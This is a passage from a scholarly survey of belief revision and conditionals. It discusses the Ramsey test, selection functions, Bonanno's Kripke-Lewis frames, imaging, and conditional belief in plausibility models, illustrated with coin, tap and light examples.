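3. By step 1, K3 * N contains both the rain and the snow.
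4. By Success, K3 * N contains N, which rules out having both. So K3 * N is inconsistent.
5. K3 and N are each consistent, so by Consistency K3 * N is consistent.

The contradiction arises at K3, where the person believes N is false. If we replace revision with expansion and read "if" as the material conditional, every premise except Consistency holds. B follows from K and A exactly when "not A or B" is already in K, as the Ramsey test requires. Consistency fails because expanding K3 by N yields every sentence. Models that treat all belief as knowledge behave the same way, so they can satisfy the Ramsey test only because conditionals hold vacuously when their conditions are believed false.

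Gärdenfors concluded that we must give up either the Ramsey test or Preservation. Most replies question step 1 instead. Lindström gives the example of someone who accepts that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand. When she learns that the oak has termites, she keeps all her factual beliefs, since the news contradicts none of them, but she drops the conditional. Similarly, the person in K1 accepts "if N, it is raining in Uppsala", and the person in K2 accepts "if N, it is snowing in Lund". Nobody in K3 can sensibly accept both. So K3 contains all the factual beliefs in K1 and K2 but not all the conditionals, and step 1 fails.

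Philosophers disagree about why conditionals behave like this. Levi holds that they are neither true nor false and so cannot belong to a belief set. Lindström holds that a conditional expresses a proposition, but a different one for each state of belief. For example, a speaker who knows only that Bizet was French can truly say that if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French, while one who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. Lindström uses Grove's spheres to prove that this version of the Ramsey test is compatible with Preservation and the other premises. It also covers conditionals inside conditionals, which Levi's account does not.

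Leitgeb (2010) holds that conditionals describe nothing and have only the inferential role that the Ramsey test gives them. He shows that both the test and Preservation then follow from natural postulates, so we don't have to choose between them, as Gärdenfors thought. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, restrict the postulates to factual sentences, because a sentence about someone's beliefs may not stay true when those beliefs change. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, also keeps conditionals out of the belief set K, and equates revising by A with believing conditionals whose truth depends on a Stalnaker-Lewis selection function.

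### Selection functions from probabilities

A person may have degrees of belief as well as plain beliefs. When she learns E, she can condition her probabilities by discarding the states where E is false and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Ideally, she should end up with the same plain beliefs whether she conditions first and then derives them from her probabilities, or derives them first and then revises them. Kelly and Lin proved in 2012 that no AGM revision meets this standard under plausible assumptions about how plain beliefs depend on probabilities.

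Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, starts instead from a rule for belief that Leitgeb proposed in 2013 and asks what kind of revision it produces. A proposition is stable for an agent if its probability stays above a threshold, such as one half, whatever she learns that is consistent with it. She believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. Let σ(E) be the strongest stable proposition after she conditions on E. σ is a selection function that takes a condition and returns a set of states, whereas Stalnaker's also takes a state.

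Mierzewski proves exactly which selection functions arise this way. For finitely many states, a threshold of one half and probabilities that are zero for no state, they are the ones that satisfy five conditions:

- σ(A) is empty only if A is empty.
- Every state in σ(A) is in A.
- If σ(A) and B have a state in common, every state in σ(A and B) is in both σ(A) and B.
- If σ(A or X) = X for each of several propositions X, then σ returns only states in those propositions when the condition is A or any of them.
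- The comparisons of probability that σ implies can all hold at once.

The last condition concerns the probability comparisons that σ implies. If σ returns only the state s from a condition made up of s and a set X, then s is more probable than X as a whole. If it returns anything else, X is at least as probable as s. We can list any number of these comparisons with the more probable side on the left. If every state appears equally often on the left and on the right, the two sides have the same total probability, so no comparison can be strict. This rules out, for instance, a cycle in which s is more probable than t, t than u, and u than s. The theorem extends to other rational thresholds with different conditions, and no two thresholds give the same class of selection functions.

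Revisions of this kind depart from AGM even when the new information is no surprise. Suppose an urn holds four red balls, three green and three blue, and someone draws one. With a threshold of one half, "red or green" is not stable, because its probability drops to one half given that the ball is green or blue. No other pair of colours is stable, and neither is any single colour, so an agent with this threshold has no belief about the colour. If she learns that the ball is not green, the probability of red rises to 4/7 and she believes it is red. That belief does not follow from her old beliefs and the new information, so it violates Inclusion. She does satisfy Preservation, the other half of Vacuity, because she never drops a belief on learning something she had not ruled out.

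She would also believe that the ball is not blue if she learned that it was green, or if she learned that it was not green. Yet she does not believe it now, which seems irrational. One defence distinguishes supposing from learning. She knows that the ball is either green or not, but she may not expect to find out which, and nothing has yet happened to change her mind. Mierzewski takes no side on this, but points out that, by Kelly and Lin's theorem, anyone who wants plain beliefs to follow probabilities must give up some principle of this sort.

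No ranking of states can reproduce these revisions. Suppose three states have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The strongest stable proposition contains just the first two, so she believes that one of them is actual. If she then learns that one of them is actual, the probability of the first rises to about 0.53, and she comes to believe that it is actual. If her beliefs came from a ranking, learning something she already believed would not change them, because the top-ranked states would stay the same.

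Conditioning on E requires dividing by the probability of E, so it works only if that probability is above zero. If Ann gives tails probability zero, Mierzewski's definitions count every sentence as believed on the condition of tails, the same vacuity as under the standard rule. If she gives tails a probability of one in a million, conditioning gives her a definite belief about the bet, but she is no longer certain that the coin landed heads.

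## Two ways of combining belief with a selection function

A selection function returns a tails state even if Ann is certain of heads, but it starts from a state, and Ann does not know exactly which state she is in. A modeller therefore has to combine the function with her beliefs to work out what she believes conditional on tails, and the order in which the two are applied affects the result.

Let B(s) be the set of states compatible with what an agent believes at s. In a plausibility model, these are the most plausible states in her information cell. In the coin model, B(h1) = {h1}, although h2 is also compatible with Ann's information. Let E be a condition and F a possible conclusion. "X ⊆ F" means that F is true at every state in X.

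| Order | Steps | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief first | Take each state compatible with her beliefs, select from each, and collect the results. | f(s′, E) ⊆ F for every s′ in B(s) | what she believes would be so if E were true |
| Selection first | Select from the state she is actually in, then read off her beliefs there. | B(s′) ⊆ F for every s′ in f(s, E) | what she would believe if E were true |

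### The mislabelled taps

The two orders can give different answers when the agent is mistaken. In an example of Bonanno's, Ann wants hot water and faces two taps marked "hot" and "cold". She does not suspect that the labels are swapped. Suppose that she turns on the tap marked hot to fill a bath and leaves the room before feeling the water. Her only reason to turn on the tap marked cold would have been to get a drink, and then she would have felt the water.

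| State | Labels | Tap Ann turned on | Water | B | State selected for "she turned on the tap marked cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | wrong | marked hot | cold | {r1} | w2 |
| w2 | wrong | marked cold | hot | {w2} | w2 |
| r1 | right | marked hot | hot | {r1} | r2 |
| r2 | right | marked cold | cold | {r2} | r2 |

At w1 Ann knows which tap she turned on but not whether its label is right, so her information cell is {w1, r1}. The condition that she turned on the tap marked cold is false at both states, so the standard rule for conditional belief is vacuous.

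The belief-first method starts from r1, the only state compatible with Ann's beliefs. From r1 the function selects r2, where the tap marked cold runs cold, so Ann believes that the other tap would have run cold. The selection-first method starts from w1 and goes to w2, where she has felt the water and believes that it is hot. So if she had turned on the other tap, she would have found that it ran hot.

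Both descriptions of Ann are correct, but Ann herself could give only the one about cold water. Only someone who knows about the labels could say what she would have found. Bonanno holds that we should use Ann's own belief to judge whether her choice was reasonable, though game theorists have based definitions of rational choice on each order.

In the original coin model, the two orders give the same result. They give different results if Bob has a toothache, which makes t2 more plausible than t1. Applying belief first leads from h1 to t1, where Bob wins. Applying selection first also leads to t1, but the most plausible state in Ann's cell there is t2. So Ann believes that Bob would have won if the coin had landed tails, but if it had landed tails, she would have believed that he had not bet.

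Applying the selection function first has an odd consequence when the condition is that the labels are wrong. This condition is true at w1, so by centering the function selects w1 itself, where Ann believes that the labels are right. On this reading, she believes that the labels are right on the condition that they are wrong. This accurately describes her actual situation, but people who suppose something don't want to end up believing its opposite.

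Leitgeb (2007), in *Beliefs in conditionals vs. conditional beliefs*, argues that believing a conditional and having a conditional belief are different states of mind. According to Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, Leitgeb's account of conditional belief first selects the closest states where the agent *believes* E, rather than those where E is true, and then checks whether she also believes F there. She therefore always believes E in the selected states. This change makes no difference in the tap example, because Ann believes that she turned on the tap marked cold at exactly the states where she did.

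### Kripke-Lewis frames

Bonanno's paper also gives the most fully worked-out theory of the belief-first approach. It uses what he calls Kripke-Lewis frames, which combine a belief relation of the kind the logician Saul Kripke introduced with a selection function of Lewis's kind. A frame consists of a set of states, a set B(s) for each state s, and a function f. B(s) must not be empty, but it need not contain s, so an agent can have false beliefs. For every state s and every condition E that is true somewhere in the frame, f must select at least one state. E must be true at every selected state (Success), and if E is true at s, then s must be selected (weak centering).

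The rule for changed beliefs is the same as the belief-first formula. After the change prompted by E, the agent believes F exactly when f(s′, E) ⊆ F for every s′ in B(s). This means she believes F after the change exactly when she already believed the conditional "if E, then F" before it.

The rule does not require E to be true at any state in B(s). Bonanno proves that the new beliefs are consistent whenever E is true somewhere in the frame, so the vacuity does not return when the agent is certain that E is false. If the coin model has no state in which the coin lands on its edge, the rule does not determine what the agent believes on that condition. For such cases, Bonanno stipulates that the agent believes only what follows logically from the condition, because this is the simplest stipulation that works.

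A modeller could also combine B and f into a single selection function for the agent, which returns from s every state reached by applying B first and then f. Laura Giordano and colleagues went further and derived the beliefs from a selection function, by applying it to a condition that is true everywhere. Bonanno objects that their constraints rule out mistaken beliefs. The constraints also force f to select the same states from every state compatible with the agent's beliefs. In the coin model, if Ann had no view about the bet, f could therefore not take h1 to t1 and h2 to t2.

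### Revision and update

Update, the kind of belief change for news that the world has changed, differs from AGM revision in that it can select differently from different states. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory of update, every state has its own ranking of the states that might come after it. To update by E, one takes each state compatible with the agent's beliefs, finds the E-states that rank best from there, and pools the results.

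Bonanno illustrates the difference with two rooms, A and B. Each has a light that comes on when something moves in the room and stays on until someone switches it off by hand. An agent outside believes the lights are either both on or both off. In one scenario, she is sure that nobody has gone in, and a camera snapshot shows her the light in B is on. In the other, she sees a robot enter B, and the robot cannot switch lights off.

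| State | Light in A | Light in B | Compatible with her beliefs? | State selected for "the light in B is on": snapshot | State selected for "the light in B is on": robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | on | off | no | | |
| s2 | on | on | yes | s2 | s2 |
| s3 | off | off | yes | s2 | s4 |
| s4 | off | on | no | | |

After the snapshot, both selections lead to s2, so she believes that both lights are on. She has learned from the snapshot which of her two possibilities is actual. After the robot goes in, the selections lead to s2 and s4, so she believes that the light in B is on and has no view about the light in A. If both lights were off before, the robot has changed only the one in B. The two models differ only in the state selected from s3.

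Two principles make up the general difference. Bonanno calls them principles of doxastic priority, "doxastic" meaning "to do with belief".

When the agent's beliefs leave E open, the first principle requires f to select, from every state in B(s), only E-states that are also in B(s). After the snapshot, f must therefore select s2 from s3. After the robot, selecting s4 violates the principle. Bonanno compares it to Stalnaker's principle for indicative conditionals, under which the selected state should, if possible, be one that the parties to the conversation have not ruled out. The first principle does not constrain selection for conditions that the agent believes are false, because no state in B(s) satisfies them.

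The second principle does apply to such conditions. It concerns all the E-states that f selects relative to the states in B(s). If F is true at any of these E-states, then every state that f selects for "E and F", relative to any state in B(s), must be one of them.

Suppose Ann saw heads and thinks that Bob bet either $10 on tails or nothing. On the condition of tails, f keeps the bet fixed, so the pool contains a state where he wins $10 and one where he wins nothing. Now suppose the condition is that the coin landed tails and Bob bet something. From the state where he bet nothing, the closest state meeting this condition might be one where he bet $1. Update allows that selection, and Ann would then believe that Bob would have won either $10 or $1. The second principle forbids it because the $1 state was not in the pool, so she must believe that he would have won $10. That is the right conclusion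 if she learns that the coin landed tails and that Bob had a bet, since she had thought that any bet would be for $10.

Bonanno proves that frames obeying both principles correspond exactly to AGM revision. Every model built on such a frame produces belief changes that extend to an AGM revision, and every AGM revision comes from some such model. Frames with weaker conditions correspond in the same way to Katsuno and Mendelzon's update. Every frame for revision is also a frame for a stronger form of update that Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed, in which each state gives a complete ranking of the others. This agrees with what Pavlos Peppas and colleagues showed by a different method in 1996, that every revision of a fixed set of beliefs can be reproduced by some update operation.

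The second half of each proof starts from a revision or update and builds a model for it. Bonanno defines f so that, at every state compatible with the agent's beliefs, it returns the states compatible with her changed beliefs. The selection function is defined from the change it is meant to reproduce. The theorems therefore show that we can always describe such changes as belief in conditionals, but not that someone who judged closeness state by state, without considering how her beliefs ought to change, would arrive at an AGM revision.

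### Supposing and learning

If changed beliefs are conditionals that the agent already believes, nothing about her needs to change. Bonanno concludes that both theories can be understood as theories of supposing, and that supposing differs from learning.

Bonanno's example is a colleague, Louis, whom he believes to be shy and sociophobic, and who has never come to a department party. There was a party yesterday, and Bonanno believes that Louis stayed away. Supposing that Louis did go, Bonanno believes that he was anxious and soon left. He does not have to change his mind to believe this, since his belief that Louis is sociophobic supports both conclusions. If Bonanno learned that Louis really had gone, he would need an explanation. Perhaps Louis is taking medication, or perhaps he is not sociophobic after all, and then he may well have stayed and enjoyed himself.

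In the model, an agent who supposes E stays at s and uses f to consult other states, whereas an agent who learns E moves to a new state with a new set B. Asking beforehand what she would believe after learning E therefore means applying f first, with "she learns E" as the condition.

The postulates give Bonanno some support. Critics have long complained that Success makes the agent absurdly trusting of new information. If she is supposing E, though, Success requires her to believe only that if E were true, E would be true. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, likewise finds Success doubtful for learning but part of the idea of supposing.

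Recovery, the disputed postulate for contraction, also becomes easier to accept. In his 2023 paper, Bonanno counts a belief as surviving the contraction by p if the agent holds it now and believes it would still be true if p were false. Removing p then amounts to supposing that p is false, so when she stops supposing this, she gets back everything she believed before.

Bonanno also cites experiments reported in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012). Forty Princeton students looked through decks of 20 cards, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other, and drew a card face down. Half of the students then saw one half of their card, say the duck, and estimated the probability that the square was green. The others estimated the same probability supposing that the card showed a duck. The average estimates were almost the same, 0.50 and 0.49. But the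 students who had seen half of the card were closer to the true proportions, with an average error of 0.09, against 0.16 for those who only supposed. With different decks and forty new students, the errors were 0.13 and 0.21.

In the third experiment the averages differed too. Students estimated how likely Bill Clinton was to have won (or lost) one swing state in the 1992 presidential election, given that he won (or lost) another. Those who watched the experimenter look up the result in the other state gave 0.64 on average. Those who only supposed it gave 0.53, only slightly above the 0.51 given by a control group that heard nothing about a second state.

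Someone who reads the theories as being about learning can reply that these experiments test how well people suppose. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that the students may have suffered from "a deficit of imagination", unable to simulate the effect of really believing the condition. If so, supposing may be an imperfect attempt to do what learning does, with the same standard for both. The results also have little bearing on a case like Ann's, because the students did not believe any of the conditions to be false.

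The example of Louis may be convincing because it shifts between the indicative and subjunctive moods. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2022) takes supposing in the indicative to follow what we would expect on learning the condition. "If Louis had gone, he would have been anxious" is easy to accept. "If Louis did go, he was anxious" is much harder to accept, because the natural thought is that if he did go, Bonanno has misjudged him. On this view, indicative supposing and learning lead to the same expectations, and the contrast in the example is the familiar one between indicatives and counterfactuals. Bonanno's semantics does not distinguish the moods.

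The axioms do not settle the dispute. Bonanno believes that Louis stayed away, so his beliefs rule out every state where Louis went, and the first priority principle has no effect. A revision frame may select either a state where a sociophobic Louis went and was miserable or one where Louis is not sociophobic and had a good time. Bonanno's example shows that the same selection function cannot be used for both questions, but it does not show that the theory fits only one of them. He claims only that his reading works, not that it is the correct one.

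His point about the usual way of telling revision from update is stronger. Neither set of axioms mentions time or change, so the contrast between a fixed and a changing world comes from how the axioms are interpreted. One remedy he considers is to put dates into the sentences, so that a model can distinguish a light that is on now from one that was on a minute ago.

Many computer scientists have kept the older reading because they need a theory of learning, for databases that receive new facts or robots whose plans fail. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, treat the input to an update as a report that the world has changed, and so they weaken Success. In their example, a robot gets the instruction to put a cup on a table and fill it. From a starting state with an intact cup, the function selects a state with a full cup on the table. The robot can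 move a broken cup but not fill it, so from a starting state with a broken cup the function selects a state with an empty cup on the table. Weakening Success suits reports and also instructions, which may be impossible to carry out. But when we suppose that a broken cup is full, we simply consider a state where it is full.

### Imaging

Lewis introduced imaging, a probabilistic form of belief, in 1976. Suppose that f always selects a single state. Imaging on E moves the probability of each state s where E is false to the state f(s, E), and each state where E is true keeps its own probability. The new probability of a state t is therefore the sum of the old probabilities of all states s for which f(s, E) = t.

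In the coin model, let Ann give h1 probability 0.9 and h2 probability 0.1. She is certain of heads, so t1 and t2 have probability zero.

| State | Ann's probability | After conditioning on tails | After imaging on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1: heads, Bob bet | 0.9 | undefined | 0 |
| h2: heads, no bet | 0.1 | undefined | 0 |
| t1: tails, Bob bet | 0 | undefined | 0.9 |
| t2: tails, no bet | 0 | undefined | 0.1 |

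Ann is certain that the coin landed heads, so conditioning on tails would mean dividing zero by zero. Imaging instead moves probability 0.9 from h1 to t1 and 0.1 from h2 to t2, so on the supposition that the coin had landed tails, she gives probability 0.9 to Bob's winning $10.

When the condition is open, both methods give a result, and the results can differ in the same way as those of revision and update. Suppose the agent outside the two rooms gives probability one half to both lights being on and one half to both being off. Conditioning on "the light in B is on" makes her certain that both are on. Imaging on it with the selections from the robot scenario makes her give probability one half to both being on and one half to only B being on.

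Katsuno and Mendelzon had called imaging a probabilistic version of update and conditioning a probabilistic version of revision. Eva and colleagues tested this comparison by letting an agent accept, under a supposition, any proposition whose probability reaches a fixed threshold. Conditioning satisfies all the AGM postulates for revision if the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logic and the threshold is above one half but no higher than about 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio). Imaging satisfies five of Katsuno and Mendelzon's nine postulates for update at any threshold above one half, and the others under further conditions. Eva and colleagues found no such conditions under which conditioning satisfies all the update postulates or imaging satisfies all the revision postulates.

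Lewis also proved that imaging gives the probability of Stalnaker's conditional. "If the coin had landed tails, Bob would have won $10" is true at h1 and false at h2, so its probability is 0.9, the same as the imaged probability that he wins. The match depends on f selecting a single state. Gärdenfors extended imaging to cases with several closest states by dividing a state's probability among them, and then the imaged probability can differ from the probability of the conditional. Someone sure that Bizet was French and Verdi Italian might divide her probability equally between a state where both are French and one where both are Italian. The imaged probability that Bizet is Italian is then one half. But if f selects both states, "if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is false, and its probability is zero.

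Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025) prove in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* that a conditional is never more probable than its consequent is after imaging on the condition. If every state has positive probability, the two probabilities are equal for every condition and consequent only if f always selects exactly one state. When f selects several, the probabilities of conditionals with the same condition no longer add up as probabilities should. In the Bizet case, "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Verdi would have been French" each get probability zero, while "one or the other would have happened" gets one.

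Imaging corresponds only to counterfactual supposing. For indicative supposing, Arló Costa follows other theorists in taking conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, so that degrees of belief can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. Someone who accepts that Oswald alone shot Kennedy gives Oswald's innocence probability zero, but she can still suppose in the indicative that he was innocent, though not that nobody shot Kennedy. "If nobody killed Kennedy, Johnson didn't become president" sounds absurd, while "if nobody had killed Kennedy, Johnson wouldn't have become president" is fine.

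Arló Costa accounts for this by distinguishing what Ann expects, which has probability one but can lose it under some suppositions, from what she is certain of, which keeps probability one under every supposition. If a condition contradicts her certainties, every sentence gets probability one on it. People do say things like "if nobody killed Kennedy, I'm the Pope". If Ann is certain of heads, giving every sentence probability one may be right for "if the coin landed tails" and a mistake only for "if the coin had landed tails".

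## Conditional belief in epistemic-plausibility models

Logicians who work with epistemic-plausibility models accept the same result as Arló Costa for plain belief on a condition known to be false, and some have reasons to want it. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets developed the theory of conditional belief for these models in *Conditional Doxastic Models* (2006) and then in a chapter of Apt and van Rooij's *New Perspectives on Games and Interaction* (2008).

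### The models and the truth condition

An epistemic-plausibility model has a set of states and, for each agent, a division of the states into information cells and a plausibility order. Every non-empty set of states within a cell must have at least one most plausible member. Because this applies to sets of two, any two states in a cell are comparable. The economist Oliver Board gives the reason for the requirement in *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology* (2002). If an infinite cell contained ever more plausible states and no most plausible one, the agent could believe everything on a condition that many states in her cell satisfy, which Board regards as plainly wrong. The requirement serves the same purpose as the limit assumption, which Lewis rejected for counterfactuals.

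Authors differ on whether the order should compare states in different cells. The models of van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, do not compare them, and the coin model follows these. The models in Baltag and Smets's chapter do. In the chapter's example, a father puts a covered coin on a table, heads up. His children, Alice and Bob, both expect heads because they know he prefers it. He then lets Alice look. Each of her cells now contains a single state, because she knows how the coin lies. Her order still ranks the heads state above the tails state, because she expected heads before she looked.

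Some authors, including Board and Demey (2018) in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, also let the order vary from state to state. If the order is the same throughout a cell, the agent knows her own beliefs, including her conditional ones. Ann knows hers, since she ranks h1 above h2 at both states.

All these authors use essentially the same rule for conditional belief, which we can write in symbols. Let cell(s) be the agent's information cell at s, and let best(X) be the set of the most plausible states in X. At s, the agent believes F on condition E if and only if

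best(E ∩ cell(s)) ⊆ F.

### Conditions inside and outside the cell

The table applies the rule to Ann at h1, where her cell is {h1, h2} and h1 is the more plausible state.

| Condition E | States where E is true | Those in Ann's cell | Most plausible | What Ann believes on condition E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob did not bet | h2, t2 | h2 | h2 | The coin landed heads and Bob lost nothing. |
| The coin landed tails or Bob did not bet | h2, t1, t2 | h2 | h2 | The coin landed heads and Bob lost nothing. |
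| The coin landed tails | t1, t2 | none | none | everything |

The first two conditions are each true at some world in Ann's cell, and the rule gives sensible results for both. The condition in the second row is that the coin landed tails or Bob did not bet. Ann saw heads, so if she learned this, she should conclude that Bob did not bet.

In the third row, no states are left. The empty set is a subset of both "Bob won $10" and "Bob did not win $10", so on that condition she believes both. The same happens with the more specific condition "The coin landed tails and Bob had bet on it", even though it is true only at t1, where he wins.

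The same thing happens whenever an agent knows that a condition is false:

1. If she knows at s that E is false, E is true at no state in her cell, so E ∩ cell(s) is empty.
2. An empty set has no most plausible members, so best(E ∩ cell(s)) is empty.
3. The empty set is a subset of every F, so she believes every F on condition E.

Conversely, if she believes a contradiction on condition E, then best(E ∩ cell(s)) is empty. Since every non-empty set of states in her cell has a most plausible member, E is true nowhere in the cell, so she knows that E is false. Her beliefs on a condition are thus contradictory exactly when she knows that the condition is false.

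The rule already contains a kind of selection function. For Ann, let g(s, E) = best(E ∩ cell(s)), which takes a state and a condition and returns a set of states. Baltag and Ciná (2016), in *Bisimulation for conditional modalities*, treat conditional belief this way and put two requirements on the function. The first is Success, and the second is that if all the states selected for E also satisfy a stronger condition, the function selects the same states for the stronger condition. Neither requires the function to select any states, and g(h1, T) is empty. By the second requirement, g(h1, E) is then also empty for every condition E stronger than T.

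Stalnaker's f, by contrast, selects a tails state from h1. The two functions also differ on centering. At h2, where the coin landed heads and Bob did not bet, f selects h2 given heads, but g selects h1 because it represents Ann's beliefs, and she is wrong about the bet.

### The case for calling it a defect

Let Carol be a second witness who also saw heads, but who thinks it more likely that Bob had not bet. Her cell is the same as Ann's, and she ranks h2 above h1. Asked what would have happened if the coin had landed tails, Ann answers that Bob would have won $10 and Carol that he would have won nothing. The rule gives them exactly the same beliefs on the condition of tails, namely all of them. The argument that this is a defect has three premises:

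1. An agent knows a proposition when it is true throughout her cell.
2. What she believes on a condition depends only on states in her cell.
3. People have definite beliefs on conditions that they know to be false, and different people have different ones.

The first two premises imply that everyone who knows a condition to be false has the same inconsistent beliefs conditional on it, which contradicts the third premise.

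Board would deny the first premise. He considers truth throughout a cell a very strong concept of knowledge, and objects in particular that it implies people always know what they do not know. He prefers Stalnaker's defeasible notion, on which Ann knows at h1 that Bob bet, because no truth she could learn would make her give up that belief. She then knows that "Bob did not bet" is false and still has consistent beliefs on that condition. This helps only with conditions that are true somewhere in her cell. Tails is true nowhere in it, so however we define knowledge, her beliefs on that condition remain contradictory unless the modeller also enlarges the cell.

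Bozdag and Roy reject the second premise for conditions known to be false, since they let the agent's beliefs given such a condition depend on states in another cell. Baltag and Smets's example shows that the premise does not follow from having a plausibility order. Alice's order covers both the heads state and the tails state, so she has a most plausible tails state. The rule excludes it only because it lies outside her cell.

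Ramsey came close to denying the third premise in his 1929 footnote. Ann's answer may fall under the exception he made for what follows from laws or hypotheses, since it follows from the terms of the bet and her belief that a bet was made. But Carol accepts the same terms and gives a different answer. Most defenders of the rule can accept that people have such opinions while denying that these opinions are conditional beliefs.

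### The defence from learning

On this view, a conditional belief is what an agent would believe after learning that the condition is true. Board reads his operator as what someone believes "on learning that" the condition holds, and van Benthem and Smets describe conditional beliefs as encoding in advance the beliefs an agent would have if she learned certain things. In their chapter for Apt and van Rooij, Baltag and Smets specify that after learning E, the agent believes that F *was* true just before she learned E. The past tense matters because learning a sentence can make it false. If someone tells Bob, who has not seen the coin, "It landed heads and you don't know it," he cannot go on believing that sentence, but he can believe that it was true until he heard it.

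The problem never arises if people learn only truths. When someone learns E, E is true at the actual state. That state is always in her cell, so she did not know that E was false. Van Benthem and Smets's law for public announcements illustrates this. A public announcement is truthful, everyone hears and accepts it, and it removes from the model every state where the announced sentence is false. If E is true, an agent believes a fact F after the announcement of E exactly when she believed F on condition E before it. If E is false, nobody can truthfully announce it, and the law holds whatever her conditional beliefs are.

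Baltag and Smets also allow for false reports. In their example, Alice has seen heads and tells Bob that she saw tails. Bob has not seen the coin and trusts her, so he believes her. If he already knew that the coin lay heads up, he would know that she was lying. Similarly, if someone tells Ann that the coin landed tails, she concludes that he is lying or mistaken.

A radical upgrade, a gentler kind of report, gives the same result. The agent makes all the states where E is true more plausible than all the others, without ruling any out. If Ann performs a radical upgrade with tails, her cell has no tails states to promote, so her order within the cell stays the same and she still believes that the coin landed heads and that Bob bet. Demey's law for conditional beliefs after a radical upgrade has a separate clause for this case.

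No report, true or false, would therefore lead Ann to the beliefs that the rule gives her on the condition of tails. A defender can conclude that these contradictory beliefs do no harm, because she never actually holds them. But for the same reason, we learn nothing about her from them. The learning interpretation also fits only part of what Baltag and Smets want from conditional belief, since they describe conditions as hypotheses too. They explain one of their requirements by remarking that an agent can consistently entertain as a hypothesis anything that she does not know to be false. But Ann can also consistently entertain the hypothesis that the coin had landed tails, which she does know to be false.

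Board makes a similar defence for games. Players who watch a game learn only truths, because they learn which moves others have made. They therefore need consistent beliefs only on true conditions. This is right for a player reacting to a move, but not for one who has decided against a move and asks what it would have led to, because she is not learning that she made it.

### Knowledge defined from conditional belief

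We can define knowledge in terms of conditional belief, because an agent's beliefs on a condition are contradictory exactly when she knows the condition to be false. She knows F if and only if she believes a contradiction on the condition that F is false. For example, Ann knows that the coin landed heads, because her beliefs on the condition that it landed tails are contradictory, but she does not know that Bob bet, because her beliefs on the condition that he did not are consistent.

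Two other definitions of knowledge are equivalent. On the first, the agent knows F if she believes F on the condition that F is false. On the second, she knows F if she believes F on every condition. If F is true throughout her cell, she believes it on every condition, including the condition that it is false. Conversely, if she believes F on the condition that F is false, then both F and its negation are true at every selected state. So no states are selected, and F is true throughout her cell. Baltag and Smets trace the first definition to Stalnaker's account of "necessarily A".

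With this definition, plain belief is a special case of conditional belief, so a logic can have conditional belief as its only basic attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conditional Doxastic Logic* lists axioms from which one can derive exactly the sentences of this language that are true at every state of every plausibility model. Several of these axioms are principles about knowledge, stated in terms of conditional belief.

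| Axiom about conditional belief | What it implies about knowledge |
|---|---|
| If the agent's beliefs on condition E are contradictory, E is false. | Whatever she knows is true. |
| If her beliefs on condition E are contradictory, so are her beliefs on "E and G". | If she knows that E is false, she knows that "E and G" is false. |
| If she believes F on condition E, then on every condition she believes that she does. | She knows what she knows. |
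| If she does not believe F on condition E, then on every condition she believes that she does not. | She knows what she does not know. |

Under this definition, if Ann has consistent beliefs conditional on tails, she does not know that the coin landed heads. An account that gives her both this knowledge and consistent conditional beliefs must therefore drop the definition and use a separate operator for knowledge, as in Bozdag and Roy's language.

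Conditional belief cannot be defined in terms of plain belief. For example, Stalnaker's player with the worlds x, y and z has the same plain beliefs whether he ranks y above z or z above y, but his beliefs on the condition that x is not actual are different.

Conditional belief can be defined in terms of knowledge and safe belief. An agent safely believes F when F is true at every state in her cell that is at least as plausible as the actual one. Van Benthem and Smets's formula for belief in F given E amounts to this: if E is true somewhere in the cell, then E is true at some state there such that F is true at every E-state at least as plausible as that one. When the agent knows that E is false, the if-clause is false, so the whole formula is true whatever F is.

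Leaving out the if-clause would make no difference to conditions that are true somewhere in the cell. But on the condition of tails, Ann would then believe nothing, not even that the coin landed tails. Success would fail, but knowledge would still be definable, since she would know F when she did not believe "not F" on the condition "not F". Defining knowledge requires only that conditions known to be false be distinguishable from the others, so it gives no reason to prefer that Ann believe everything on those conditions rather than nothing. Neither choice represents her opinion about what Bob would have won.

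*Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* proves that the language of safe belief is strictly more expressive than that of conditional belief, so safe belief cannot be defined from conditional belief. The paper also considers degrees of belief. An agent believes F to degree 0 if F is true at the most plausible states, to degree 1 if it is also true at the next most plausible, and so on. Belief to a degree high enough to cover the whole cell is knowledge, because F is then true at every state in the cell. The degree required varies from cell to cell.

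### How much consistency survives

AGM's Consistency postulate guarantees that Ann's beliefs are consistent after she revises by tails, because tails is not a logical contradiction. In plausibility models, her beliefs conditional on a proposition are consistent only if she does not know that the proposition is false. Baltag and Smets call their version of AGM "epistemic". In it, an agent's revised beliefs are consistent only if the new information is compatible with what she knows, whereas the original requires only that the information not be a logical contradiction.

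Board does not adopt the AGM postulate, for two reasons. First, agents in his language can learn sentences about beliefs as well as facts, so the postulate would have to refer to consistency in the logic it helps to define. Second, it would require every consistent sentence to be true at some state of the model. Grove's models meet this requirement because his states are sets of sentences, but Board finds it artificial to describe reality in terms of language. He replaces the postulate with a weaker axiom: if E is true, the agent's beliefs on learning E are consistent. This axiom corresponds to requiring that the agent's cell always contain the actual state.

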